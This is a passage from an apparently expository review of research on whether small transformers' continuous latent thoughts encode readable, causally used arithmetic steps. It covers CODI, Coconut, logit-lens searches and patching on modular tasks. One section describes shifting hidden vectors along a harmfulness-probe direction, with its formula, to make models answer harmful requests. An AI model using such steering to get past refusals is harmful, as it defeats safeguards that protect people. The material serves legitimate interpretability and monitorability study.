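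Traces don't help if they skip the hardest step. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network with about 10.6 million parameters that wrote out its reasoning but scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, it listed all six products correctly (36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9) but gave their sum as 43992 instead of 42269. Its traces had no running sums, so it had to add as many as nine numbers at once. The paper concludes that six layers can't do this, although they may be able to and the sum may just be hard to learn without intermediate totals.

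### Column values without any traces

A newer experiment makes it doubtful that six layers are too few. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit multiplication problems, using only questions and answers. The network trained on digits written next to each other got 1% right, while three networks trained with a space between digits got 89%, 80% and 78%. The researchers trained only one network without spaces, but the gap is large.

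One proposed explanation for why spaces between digits help is that the network predicts each digit from the position just before it, and without spaces, that position also has to represent the previous digit. Spaces also give the network more positions to compute in, which could explain the benefit too. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Satariyan and colleagues then did the kind of patching missing from the earlier study. They found that the middle-layer hidden vectors at the space before each answer digit lay on a ring, ordered by the size of the incoming carry. To test whether the network used this ring, they paired problems with the same column sum but different carries.

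Suppose the thousands column in two problems sums to 57 before the incoming carry, which is 10 in the first problem and 5 in the second. The totals are 67 and 62, so the answer digits are 7 and 2. If the vector before the digit encodes this information, copying it from the second problem into the first should change the 7 to a 2.

For carries of 10 and 5, the patch produced the predicted digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patches after the sixth layer would be uninformative, because the vector there determines the digit by itself. For other differences between the carries, patching the thousands column up to the fifth layer shifted the network's original digit by the predicted amount 95% to 100% of the time, averaged over two of the trained networks.

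Results for the next three columns to the left were weaker. In the ten-thousands column, patching the space before the digit had no effect until after the fifth layer, and then worked in only 15% of cases. Patching the space before the digit to its left worked in 36% to 39% of cases in the third and fourth layers. The carry seems to reach that position first and move to its own column later.

Because the paired problems had the same column sum, 57, the patch could have transferred either the carry, 5, or the combined value, 62. A donor with a column sum of 54 and a carry of 5 would distinguish the two. The answer digit would be 2 if the vector held only the carry (57 + 5 = 62) and 9 if it held the combined value (54 + 5 = 59). Satariyan and colleagues suggest this kind of test but didn't run it.

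Either way, their network uses a value from the column method, although it never saw a trace. The internalised network may not have learned its column values from traces either. The traces may only have helped training get past the point where answer-only networks get stuck.

### Is the difficulty specific to this setup?

Bai and colleagues attribute the answer-only failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the question. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these dependencies come from writing the problem as a line of digits and giving it to a transformer, not from multiplication itself. Wei laid out the products of each pair of bits from two binary numbers on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to apply one local rule repeatedly, moving products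 into their columns and passing carries to neighbouring cells. Trained on numbers of two to six bits, the network got every tested product right at 4,096 bits.

This result shows that multiplication is easy with the right layout and supervision at every step. The grid already contains every digit product, the training data gave the correct next state at each step, and the network could take more steps for longer numbers. A transformer reading a line of digits still has to combine digits that are far apart.

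Wei also cites Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining training techniques. The low score for answer-only training therefore depends on the particular combination of network, data format and training method, and is not a general limit.

The same caution applies to the internalised network's solution, which Bai and colleagues found in a two-layer network trained from scratch on a single task with numbers of the same length. Two layers gave it little room to complete four partial products, each with its own carries, and then add them. Gathering the digit products by column takes fewer successive steps. Deng and colleagues' 12-layer GPT-2 and 32-layer Mistral models had more room to keep the written procedure, and the two-layer results can't show whether they did.

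## Can the steps be read from continuous thoughts, and does the model use them?

On grade-school arithmetic, researchers can often read intermediate results from continuous thoughts, and patching experiments on one CODI model show that some of these results affect its answers. The evidence for Coconut is mixed, partly because the most negative findings come from models tested on different tasks from the one on which they learned to use continuous thoughts.

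The first evidence came from the CODI paper, in which Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to the final-layer vector of each thought and kept the five most likely tokens. On problems the model answered correctly, these tokens matched the intermediate results of the reference solution 97.1% of the time when there was one result, 83.9% when there were two and 75.0% when there were three. They don't report how often results from an unrelated problem would match, and a small number has a fair chance of appearing by accident in six lists of five tokens.

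Shen and colleagues also checked which tokens each thought attended to, and found that these often included the operands. In their worked example, the second thought attends to 1 and 7 and decodes as 7, as it should if the model is multiplying them. But the result would look the same if the model had only copied the 7. Other thoughts, which fell between those with readable results, decoded to nothing meaningful. They suggest that the model may need an extra pass to complete each calculation.

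To test whether the thoughts contain more than these numbers, they trained GPT-2 to write only the decoded results, such as "20, 7, 27", before its answer. It got 34.0% of GSM8K right, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. They concluded that CODI learns something richer than a list of results. But CODI is also trained to write full equations, which the comparison model was not, and this difference in training may explain the whole gap.

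### Searching for a complete solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched Coconut and CODI models, built on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, for whole solutions instead of single numbers. They used GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K whose traces contain only equations. Removing problems with incomplete traces left 1,194 test problems. Many problems have more than one valid solution, so they added alternative traces from another dataset, which brought the median to five traces per problem.

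In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The trace for her total time is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. These are the numbers that the logit lens shows for Coconut on GPT-2, with the thoughts numbered from 0:

| Thought | Numbers among the three likeliest tokens | Match in the trace |
|---|---|---|
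| 0 | 3, 10 | operands of the first step |
| 1 | 30, −20, 20 | first result |
| 2 | none | |
| 3 | 5, 8 | operands of the second step |
| 4 | 40, 7.0, 44 | second result |
| 5 | 30 | first result again |
| 6 | 70, 74 | answer |

Few examples are this tidy, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from the answer:

1. Check that the correct answer is among the ten likeliest tokens at the position where the model answers. This is always true if the model was right.
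2. Look for the operands of the last step, 30 and 40, among the ten likeliest tokens of each thought.
3. For each one found, look for its own operands in earlier thoughts: 10 and 3 for the 30, and 5 and 8 for the 40.
4. Count the trace as found only if every number turns up and operands always come before their results.

In a looser version of the search, numbers in the question also count as operands, so only 30 and 40 have to appear in the thoughts.

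For Coconut on GPT-2, the strict search found the reference trace in 54% of correctly answered problems and at least one valid trace in 65%. The looser search raised the second figure to 93%. In the other three models, the strict search succeeded in 8% to 17% of correct cases and the looser one in 65% to 71%. The thoughts of these three models mostly contain results without operands, so a "complete trace" in their case is a set of intermediate results that fits the question. The models could still be calculating step by step, because a model can fetch operands from the question by attention as needed.

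The looser search is also too easy to pass on one-step problems. These have no intermediate result, so if the model answers correctly and both operands are in the question, the thoughts don't have to contain anything for the search to succeed.

As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search with traces from other problems of the same length. Even when they tried five random traces per problem, they found one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the thoughts clearly contain information about each problem. But this baseline is easy to beat, because most of the numbers in a random trace are unrelated to the question. A harder baseline would use traces that combine the question's own numbers incorrectly, such as 10 × 8 = 80 for Carmen's puzzles.

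At least the logit lens, unlike the linear probes in the multiplication experiments, can't have learned to do the sums itself.

### Finding a trace that the model didn't follow

The looser search also found a valid trace in 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong. In one of them, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 reached 40 but answered 140, apparently because it added instead of subtracting. The search still found the correct trace because 60 was also among the likely tokens at the answer position.

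The search can also miss a solution. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46. The reference trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. The model's thoughts contained 36 and 46 but no 76, so it probably added all three numbers at once. In another problem, the reference trace writes 30% as 30/100, while the model seems to have represented it as 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue from cases like these that their figures are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. But the search can also produce false positives, as the Bailey problem shows.

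The success rate fell as solutions got longer, from 99% for two steps to 38% for five with Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% with CODI on GPT-2. Liang and Pan saw a similar loss of early results when they gave CODI longer sequences in modular arithmetic.

### Checking a step by changing the question

The backward search works only if the solution is known in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, instead proposes steps from the thoughts and tests them. It takes the most likely whole number in a thought as the result of a step, then lists every way to get that number by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three available numbers. These can come from the question, earlier results or a nearby earlier thought. For each candidate, it changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the number in the thought changes as the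 candidate calculation implies.

Suppose Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. In CODI on Llama, thought 2 decodes as 17. This could be 22 − 5, but 5 + 22 − 10 also gives 17. Changing the question separates the two:

| Change to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 would become | 22 − 5 would become | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
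| 5 to 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 to 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The method then verifies 22 + 17 = 39 at thought 4 and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, and joins the steps into a trace.

Each step gets three such checks. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method verified a trace for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one check, 84% if it had to pass two and 67% if it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most informative, since the wrong candidate in the medals problem also passed one of its three checks. But a failed check doesn't prove that a step is missing. For example, when Ali had 21 medals, the thoughts correctly changed to 16 and 37, but the model answered 367 instead of 370.

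Verification rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. A failed trace could therefore signal a wrong answer even when the right one is unknown. The size of the base model made little difference for CODI, but switching from GPT-2 to Llama lowered Coconut's verification rate by up to 49 points.

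The test used only 460 problems, because every number had to be a single token and different from the others. Within those limits, it shows that the values in the thoughts change with the question as the steps require, but not that the answer depends on them. If the model calculated 17 and 39 again at the answer position and used only those copies, the thoughts would pass the same checks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that neither of their methods establishes that the model uses the traces.

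### How much the answers depend on the thoughts

A cruder test from the same researchers does change the thoughts. They replaced each thought with the average of all thoughts at that position, which removes whatever is specific to the problem. They also cut the thoughts short to see how many the model needed before its answer stopped changing:

| Model | Normal accuracy (%) | Loss with averaged thoughts (points) | Share of thoughts needed (%) |
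|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1 | 26.0 | 69 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2 | 31.5 | 54 |
| Coconut, Llama | 35.7 | 5.8 | 23 |
| CODI, Llama | 56.0 | 25.0 | 38 |

Three of the models depend heavily on their thoughts for arithmetic. Both GPT-2 models scored below the 16.8% that GPT-2 reached when trained on answers alone. Coconut on Llama hardly depends on its thoughts, and with averaged thoughts it was about as accurate as a Llama model trained on answers alone (30.1%). This is also the model with the large drop in verified traces. It may do more of the calculation outside its thoughts.

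These results seem to conflict with the finding that models trained to answer with or without thoughts often do equally well both ways. The difference probably comes from training. A model trained always to produce thoughts before answering can come to depend on them, while one also trained to answer directly may not use them. Coconut on GPT-2 got 22% right both with and without thoughts when trained to answer in every mode, compared with 33.1% when trained always to produce thoughts.

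The effect of continuous thoughts on accuracy can even change direction between versions of the same experiment. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained CODI on Llama to answer in all three modes, it scored 33.7% with thoughts and 36.1% without. In the earlier experiment they copied, the figures were 41.6% and 36.7%. The earlier model was also trained on commonsense questions, so the data differed as well as the training run.

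### Replacing one intermediate result

Averaging a thought removes everything specific to the problem, so it can't show which part the model needed. The December 2025 study that included the earlier experiment also tested individual results in a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B. It used 1,000 three-step word problems, made by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

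The logit lens showed the first intermediate result, 8, in the third vector and the second, 16, in the fifth (thoughts 2 and 4 when counting from 0, as in the crossword table). Intermediate results were highly probable even in problems the model got wrong. The final answer wasn't readable, which makes sense because CODI's training traces leave out the last step.

The researchers then replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate results. It fell when the results differed, but only if the replacement was at the third or fifth vector. The model therefore needed the right values at these two positions, whichever problem they came from.

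A further experiment tested whether replacing a vector changes the answer in a predictable way. If the fifth vector normally holds 16 and its replacement holds 20, a model that uses the value should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than it did with no replacement or with a random vector, but still not very often. The question was still in the input, and the model could partly recompute the 16 from it. This is good evidence that the model uses the second result, but not that it gets that result only from the continuous thoughts.

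To test how much the thoughts contribute on their own, the researchers removed the numbers from the question by averaging, but kept its structure. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original thoughts brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Thoughts from other problems raised accuracy just as much if they had the same intermediate results, but didn't raise it if the results were different. The thoughts in this experiment therefore contributed mostly intermediate results. The gap between 20% and 55% suggests that the model normally also needs information from the question.

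The templates all had the same number of steps, so each result was in a predictable place. Problems with a less regular structure would be harder to test. The model also learned to write ordinary traces while learning to produce continuous thoughts, which may have led it to represent the steps readably. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give the same warning about their own results. A model that learned to produce continuous thoughts without written examples might be much harder to read.

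Reinforcement learning could also change how much a model relies on its thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) trains a chess model with continuous thoughts and then with reinforcement learning, and argues that what the model learned is mainly in its weights, not in a scratchpad of thoughts. It points out that earlier studies never compared a model before and after reinforcement learning.

### Do thoughts alternate between storing and computing?

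In Shen and colleagues' example, every other thought was unreadable. Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Scratchpad Thinking*, where they conclude that CODI's even-numbered thoughts store numbers and its odd-numbered thoughts do the calculations. They used attention analysis, activation patching and probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

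They give two pieces of causal evidence. Interfering with the features for numbers did the most damage at the storage thoughts, and when they forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after each computation thought. This fits a cycle in which the model loads the operands, combines them and then loads the next ones. But accuracy would jump in much the same way if the unreadable thoughts did nothing, so the main evidence for storage is the damage from interfering with them.

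*neverix's shortform*, a LessWrong post, described an informal reproduction on GPT-2 that found intermediate results in the odd-numbered thoughts and seemingly random characters in the even-numbered ones. The even-numbered thoughts attended most strongly to the thought just before them, as they would if they stored its result. Another informal study, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, found intermediate results mainly in thoughts 2 and 4 and presented this as support for the idea that even-numbered thoughts store numbers.

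These two accounts seem to contradict each other about which thoughts contain the results, but they may just number the thoughts differently. If the second study counts from 0, its thoughts 2 and 4 are the third and fifth vectors, which neverix would call odd. A readable result in the same vector would then be evidence of computation in one account and of storage in the other. These roles are hard to separate just by reading the vectors, because a thought that contains a newly calculated result also makes it available to later thoughts.

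The patching experiments on Llama don't support the idea that the unreadable thoughts store intermediate results. Replacing any one of these thoughts with a vector from a problem with different intermediate results didn't lower accuracy. The thoughts could still hold spare copies of results, which replacing one thought at a time wouldn't reveal.

The alternation also differs between models, so it is at best a feature of some CODI models rather than of reasoning in continuous thoughts generally. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw something like it in CODI on GPT-2, but no clear alternation in CODI on Llama and none in Coconut. In the crossword problem, for example, Coconut has operands in thought 0, a result in thought 1 and no numbers in thought 2.

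### Interventions that hardly changed the answer

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) present the strongest evidence against the view that continuous thoughts are reasoning steps. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to use Coconut's method with five thoughts, then compared the effects of changing the thoughts with the effects of changing written traces.

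In the first experiment, the models received harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, then shifted the hidden vectors just far enough for the probe to classify them as safe. If the probe estimates the probability of harm for a vector e as σ(w·e + b), where σ turns a score into a probability, the smallest shift that lowers it to P₀ is

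ẽ = e − [(w·e + b − log(P₀ / (1 − P₀))) / ‖w‖²] w

The shift counted as a success if it led the model to answer the harmful request, as judged by GPT-4o. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and exchanged the thoughts or written traces of different questions. The results, in %, were:

| Model | Success, shifted traces | Success, shifted thoughts | Accuracy, swapped traces | Accuracy, swapped thoughts |
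|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 5.0 | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9 | 0.0 | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.9 | 9.6 | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9 | 0.0 | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 |

Llama 2's 75.2% may be a copying error, since it is the same as Qwen's and nearly twice Llama 2's score with thoughts. A similar experiment that tried to make the models sound cheerful also worked much better on written traces than on thoughts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning without them.

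The conclusion is reasonable for Zhang and colleagues' models on these tests, but it doesn't extend to arithmetic. The models had learned to produce thoughts only on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that smaller Coconut models gave the same answers to puzzles like these without any thoughts, so Zhang and colleagues' models may never have learned to put anything useful in theirs. The test questions were also about other subjects, and large pretrained models can often answer such questions directly.

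The fine-tuned models' writing seems to have deteriorated. In the cheerfulness experiment, Llama 3's output had a perplexity of 238, compared with 11 for the original model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so a rise this large suggests badly disrupted writing. Perplexity also rose in two of the other three models.

The shifting experiment also tests for a different kind of content, the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful, rather than an intermediate result. A model could store an intermediate result such as the number 17 in a thought and keep its judgement of the request somewhere else. The swapping experiment is closer to the patching tests on CODI. It shows that the thoughts had little influence on accuracy, although 8% to 23% of individual answers changed.

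Zhang and colleagues also plotted the thoughts and found them far from the model's input vectors for ordinary tokens, which they take as a further sign that the thoughts are hard to interpret. But the thoughts were just as far from those vectors in a model with no Coconut training. The logit lens also compares thoughts with the output layer, not the input vectors, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could use it to read numbers from vectors of the same kind in their models.

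The disagreement between these studies therefore comes mainly from the tasks. A small model uses its continuous thoughts for arithmetic but apparently not for the logic puzzles. Differences between models also matter, as the weak effect of averaged thoughts in Coconut on Llama shows. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), also relying partly on causal tests, conclude that continuous thoughts are compressed but faithful representations of reasoning. This is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues conclude, and neither conclusion holds for every model and task.

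### Shortcuts in the training data

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut encourages models to use shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions after changing the options so that C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of this model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original questions.

The effect was larger on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The researchers put a long passage about the correct answer before each training question, without saying that it was the answer. The model could then score well by naming whatever the passage was about. This model got almost every test question right when the passage was about the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost none when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages got slightly over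 60% right in all three conditions.

This shows that Coconut training doesn't prevent a model from learning a strong shortcut. The experiment can't establish whether continuous thoughts cause the problem, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same altered data with written traces or with answers alone. Training would push any language model to use a passage that always reveals the answer.

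They do offer one argument that the thoughts cause the model to follow the shortcut. Coconut introduces thoughts gradually, and the first pass through the data used only written traces. After that pass, about 20% of the model's errors on misleading passages followed the shortcut, and from the second pass onwards nearly all of them did. But by then the model had also seen the shortcut twice as often. Training another copy for the same number of passes without thoughts would show whether the thoughts or the extra exposure caused the increase.

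## Why do some intermediate steps disappear in longer problems?

CODI's continuous thoughts show fewer of the intermediate results as problems get longer. Liang and Pan studied this in a small model, where they knew every correct intermediate state. The model computes and uses these states when a problem has two or three steps, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two are decodable. Liang and Pan argue that later steps can erase the effect of earlier ones, so the model doesn't need to keep the early states. This explains much of the loss in very long problems. In moderately long ones, however, most early states still affect the answer, and the model probably doesn't compute them as separate values.

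### Short problems

Liang and Pan trained a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, using CODI's mix of written traces and six continuous thoughts. It reads a list of numbers from 1 to 49 and has to update a state with each one:

s₁ = x₁

s_t = s_{t−1}·x_t + 1 (mod 50)

Each update is one hop, so a two-hop problem has three inputs, one intermediate state (s₂) and an answer (s₃). For n-hop problems, training used 2,500 examples of each length from one to n + 1 inputs.

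On two-hop problems, all six thoughts hold s₂, with logit-lens probabilities of 0.359 to 0.709, while attention carries x₃ directly to the answer position. The model seems to combine the two only at that position.

The thoughts differ in how much they contribute. Blocking attention to all of them and the markers around them cut accuracy to 3.8%. Restoring attention to any one of the first four thoughts brought accuracy back to between 80% and 97%. Restoring it to the fifth alone gave 47%, to the sixth 28%, and to the marker before the thoughts only 4.9%.

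That marker still has a large effect on the answer. When Liang and Pan swapped states between questions with different values of s₂, a swap at the marker produced the other question's answer 90.1% of the time. A swap at the first thought did so 80.1% of the time, falling to 71.5% at the second, 0.5% at the fifth and 0% at the sixth. Since the answer position gets almost no useful information directly from the marker, the marker must affect the answer through the thoughts that follow it. The model has apparently computed s₂, or gathered what it needs to compute it, before the first thought begins.

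Changing a late copy of s₂ has little effect because the answer position can still read the early copies. So in two-hop problems, the thoughts work more like storage for one number than like six successive calculations.

In three-hop problems, the model has two intermediate states to compute. The logit lens decodes s₂ early in the thoughts and s₃ mainly at the marker that ends them. Patching results are consistent with this order: when x₁ or x₂ is corrupted, patching in clean activations at the early thoughts restores much of the accuracy. Patching works best at the closing marker when x₃ is corrupted, and at the answer position when x₄ is corrupted. Liang and Pan saw this sequence in most of the small models they trained, but in some runs only s₃ appeared.

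### Only the last states remain

In problems with four or more hops, the full sequence of intermediate states is no longer decodable. In a five-hop problem, s₄ is decodable in the early thoughts and s₅ towards the end, but s₂ and s₃ are missing. In a seven-hop problem, only s₆ and s₇ are decodable. Often only the last intermediate state is, and this pattern held at 31 hops. The final input still goes directly to the answer position.

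Information from earlier inputs still passes through the thoughts. When the researchers corrupted one of these inputs, patching clean activations into certain thoughts recovered some of the accuracy, generally more for later inputs than for earlier ones. A late state could carry this information by itself, since it depends on the inputs before it.

Giving the model more thoughts didn't bring the early states back. Liang and Pan tried 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 20 thoughts on problems with up to 31 hops, and the pattern hardly changed. Using two to seven layers and two to eight attention heads also made little difference. Yu's internalised Mistral seemed to run out of layers, but here each thought adds another pass through the network, so 20 thoughts give the three-layer model 60 successive layers. The model could in principle use each thought for one update, but it didn't learn to do so.

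A lack of storage doesn't seem to be the reason either. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) describes networks that follow several chains of links at once and carry a limited number of memory slots from one repetition to the next. Their accuracy drops sharply when there are fewer slots than chains. But Liang and Pan's task has only one chain, and the two-hop results show that a single thought can hold the chain's current state.

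### How a later update can erase an earlier state

Liang and Pan's explanation begins with what multiplication does to a remainder. Suppose the next input is 10. Modulo 50, the states 3 and 8 both become 31:

3 × 10 + 1 = 31

8 × 10 + 1 = 81, which leaves 31

This update gives the same result for every state ending in 3 or 8, such as 3, 8, 13 and 18, so nothing after it can depend on which one came before. It sends all 50 possible states to 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, with ten going to each.

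Modulo 41, the same update takes 3 to 31 and 8 to 40, so the two states remain distinct. Any other update would also keep them distinct, because 41 is prime and multiplying by a number from 1 to 40 never takes two different states to the same one.

In general, multiplying by x merges states in groups of d, where d is the largest number that divides both x and the modulus. An update preserves all the information about the previous state only if d = 1. For modulus 50, that rules out even numbers and multiples of 5. Of the numbers from 1 to 49, 25 are odd, and five of those are multiples of 5, which leaves 20. The chance that a random update preserves everything is therefore

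u = 20/49 ≈ 0.41

The chance that the last k updates all do so is uᵏ, or about 7% for three updates. If L is the length of the unbroken run of such updates at the end of a problem with T updates, its average is

E[L] = u + u² + … + u^T = u(1 − u^T)/(1 − u)

For long problems, this approaches 20/29, or about 0.69, so on average less than one update separates the answer from the most recent loss of information. Liang and Pan conclude that the model can rely on a compressed summary of the past plus the last few updates, and they call such problems compressible. With a prime modulus, u is 1 and the run covers the entire problem, so the model has to carry the full state throughout.

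The argument is right about the direction of the effect but makes the past look less important than it is. Multiplying by 2 merges the states only in pairs, so 25 different ones remain, and the model still has to know which it is in. To make an earlier state irrelevant, the later multipliers must together contain every factor of the modulus. Multiplying by 10 and then by 5 is enough, since

(10s + 1) × 5 + 1 = 50s + 6

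which leaves 6 whatever s was. With random inputs and a modulus of 50, it takes an average of about ten updates before an earlier state stops mattering completely.

### Accuracy for ten different moduli

Liang and Pan trained models with each modulus from 41 to 50, on problems with up to 32 inputs, and compared CODI with the same network trained on answers alone or on written traces. The table also includes two values calculated from the update rule: the share of updates that preserve all information about the previous state, and the average number of updates before an earlier state no longer affects the current one. Accuracy is the percentage correct across all problem lengths.

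| Modulus | Updates that preserve everything (%) | Updates until a state stops mattering | Answers only | CODI | Written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 34 | 6 | 45.6 | 91.1 | 100 |
| 45 | 55 | 8 | 39.9 | 67.1 | 100 |
| 42 | 29 | 9 | 35.7 | 66.4 | 100 |
| 50 | 41 | 10 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 100 |
| 44 | 47 | 15 | 18.4 | 34.2 | 97.3 |
| 49 | 88 | 16 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 46 | 49 | 45 | 5.9 | 16.7 | 93.6 |
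| 41 | 100 | never | 5.4 | 8.7 | 100 |
| 43 | 100 | never | 5.3 | 8.6 | 28.7 |
| 47 | 100 | never | 2.1 | 8.3 | 90.9 |

CODI's accuracy falls steadily as earlier states matter for longer. Liang and Pan's argument uses the share of updates that preserve everything, but this predicts accuracy less well than how long earlier states matter. The share is only slightly lower for modulus 46 than for 45, yet CODI scores 16.7% with 46 and 67.1% with 45. This is probably because 46 is 2 × 23. Even multipliers merge its states in pairs, but only multiplying by 23 removes the rest of the information, and that input comes up once in 45 updates.

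This is good evidence that forgetting makes the problems easier. It is weaker evidence about continuous thoughts in particular, because the network trained on answers alone has the same ranking. It also covers only ten moduli, and the poor result for written traces with modulus 43 suggests that some networks failed for other reasons.

With a prime modulus, the late-state pattern disappears as well, and the logit lens no longer finds even the last intermediate state in the thoughts. CODI's accuracy suggests that this is because it learned only a single update. It scored between 8.3% and 8.7% with these three moduli. If every length counts equally, a model that solved problems with one or two inputs and guessed on all the others would score between 8.2% and 8.5%. Liang and Pan also report that with modulus 41, a model trained only on problems of up to two hops showed no reliable intermediate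 state.

A similar but less precise estimate for modulus 50 gives a score of roughly 40% to 50% for a model that uses only the last four or five updates and guesses what came before. CODI's 44.0% is therefore not evidence that it follows a whole chain of 31 updates. It may ignore most of the early inputs, including some that matter.

### The same test with lookup tables

Prime and composite moduli differ in other ways besides whether updates merge states, so Liang and Pan built a second task without arithmetic. It has 50 states and eight functions, each a fixed table that maps every state to a next state. A problem gives a starting state and a list of functions to apply. Some functions are reversible, meaning they only rearrange the states. The others map the 50 states onto a smaller set of 1 to 49 states. The researchers varied the share of reversible functions from none to all.

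On two-hop and three-hop problems, the intermediate states appeared in order regardless of the mix of functions. When an earlier function was corrupted, patching the thoughts restored much of the accuracy, but information about the last function again went directly to the answer position. On problems with seven or nine hops, only the last intermediate state was readily decodable if some functions merged states, and none were if all the functions were reversible. The late-state pattern and its disappearance therefore don't depend on modular arithmetic.

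Reversibility alone doesn't explain the failure with prime moduli, though. With eight reversible functions, the model still showed its intermediate states for up to four hops, but with modulus 41 it failed at two. A likely reason is that the model has more facts to learn with modulus 41. Eight functions on 50 states give 400 possible updates, while 40 multipliers on 41 states give 1,640.

The five-hop results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model drops early states because it doesn't need them. When every function merged states, the full sequence remained visible. With a mixture of merging and reversible functions, only the late states remained visible, and with reversible functions alone the trace collapsed. The model kept its early states in the condition where they should matter least. Liang and Pan's interpretation, a trade-off between task difficulty and model capacity,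 fits better. Merging makes a problem easier, and the model can follow every step of an easier problem. When the problem gets too hard for that, merging lets the model rely on only the last few steps.

Each mixture uses a fixed set of eight randomly chosen functions, so a single function that maps nearly every state to the same output could have a large effect. Repeating the experiment with many sets would show how much of the difference comes from the mixture itself rather than from the particular functions chosen.

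### What training requires of the thoughts

CODI gives its thoughts no intermediate targets, so something else in the training must produce the late states. To find out what, Liang and Pan removed parts of the training on problems with up to 31 hops. The last intermediate state was still decodable after they removed the loss that matches the student's hidden vector to the teacher's. It no longer appeared reliably when they also removed the loss for writing the trace.

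The same network serves as teacher and student, so learning to write each state probably shapes the representations it also uses for its thoughts. Matching one vector before the answer seems less important. A model can also represent intermediate states without seeing traces. In a three-layer network trained only on answers, without any thoughts, the full sequence of states was decodable on five-hop problems, each at the position of the next input. This sequence almost vanished in a five-layer version. Small changes to a network, such as two extra layers, can therefore determine whether its steps are readable.

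Other training methods give the thoughts intermediate targets. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) contrasts CODI with SIM-CoT, a variant that trains a separate decoder to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought. A model trained this way can't drop an early step without raising its training loss.

Supervised states can also help with long problems. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a model that, in tests with up to 100 updates, handled sequences longer than any in its training better than a model that wrote out its reasoning. One of the tasks was parity, where the model tracks whether a sequence of flips leaves a switch on or off. Flips are reversible, so every flip affects the final answer. Parity has only two states, which makes it much easier than arithmetic modulo 41, but the result shows that the failure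 of Liang and Pan's model isn't a general limit on hidden reasoning with reversible steps.

### Unnecessary, undetected or never computed?

For problems with 31 updates modulo 50, most of the missing states are unnecessary. On average, ten updates are enough to erase a state completely, so the first 20 or so usually have no effect on the answer and a model could ignore them.

In a five-hop problem, the four updates after s₂ erase it completely in about 18% of cases. In the other 82%, the answer still depends partly on s₂. The state just before the last visible one always matters at least a little, because no single input from 1 to 49 can erase it completely. When only s₅ is decodable, the model must therefore have had some information about s₄ if it computed s₅ correctly.

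The model may have used s₄ in a form that the logit lens can't read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe explain that in CODI, each thought passes through a small trained network before it becomes the next input, so the thought doesn't have to be in the output layer's format. Liang and Pan's logit lens plots also average over layers, which would make a state that is readable in only one layer look faint. The model might also compute early states before the thoughts begin, at the positions of the inputs, as the network trained on answers alone did.

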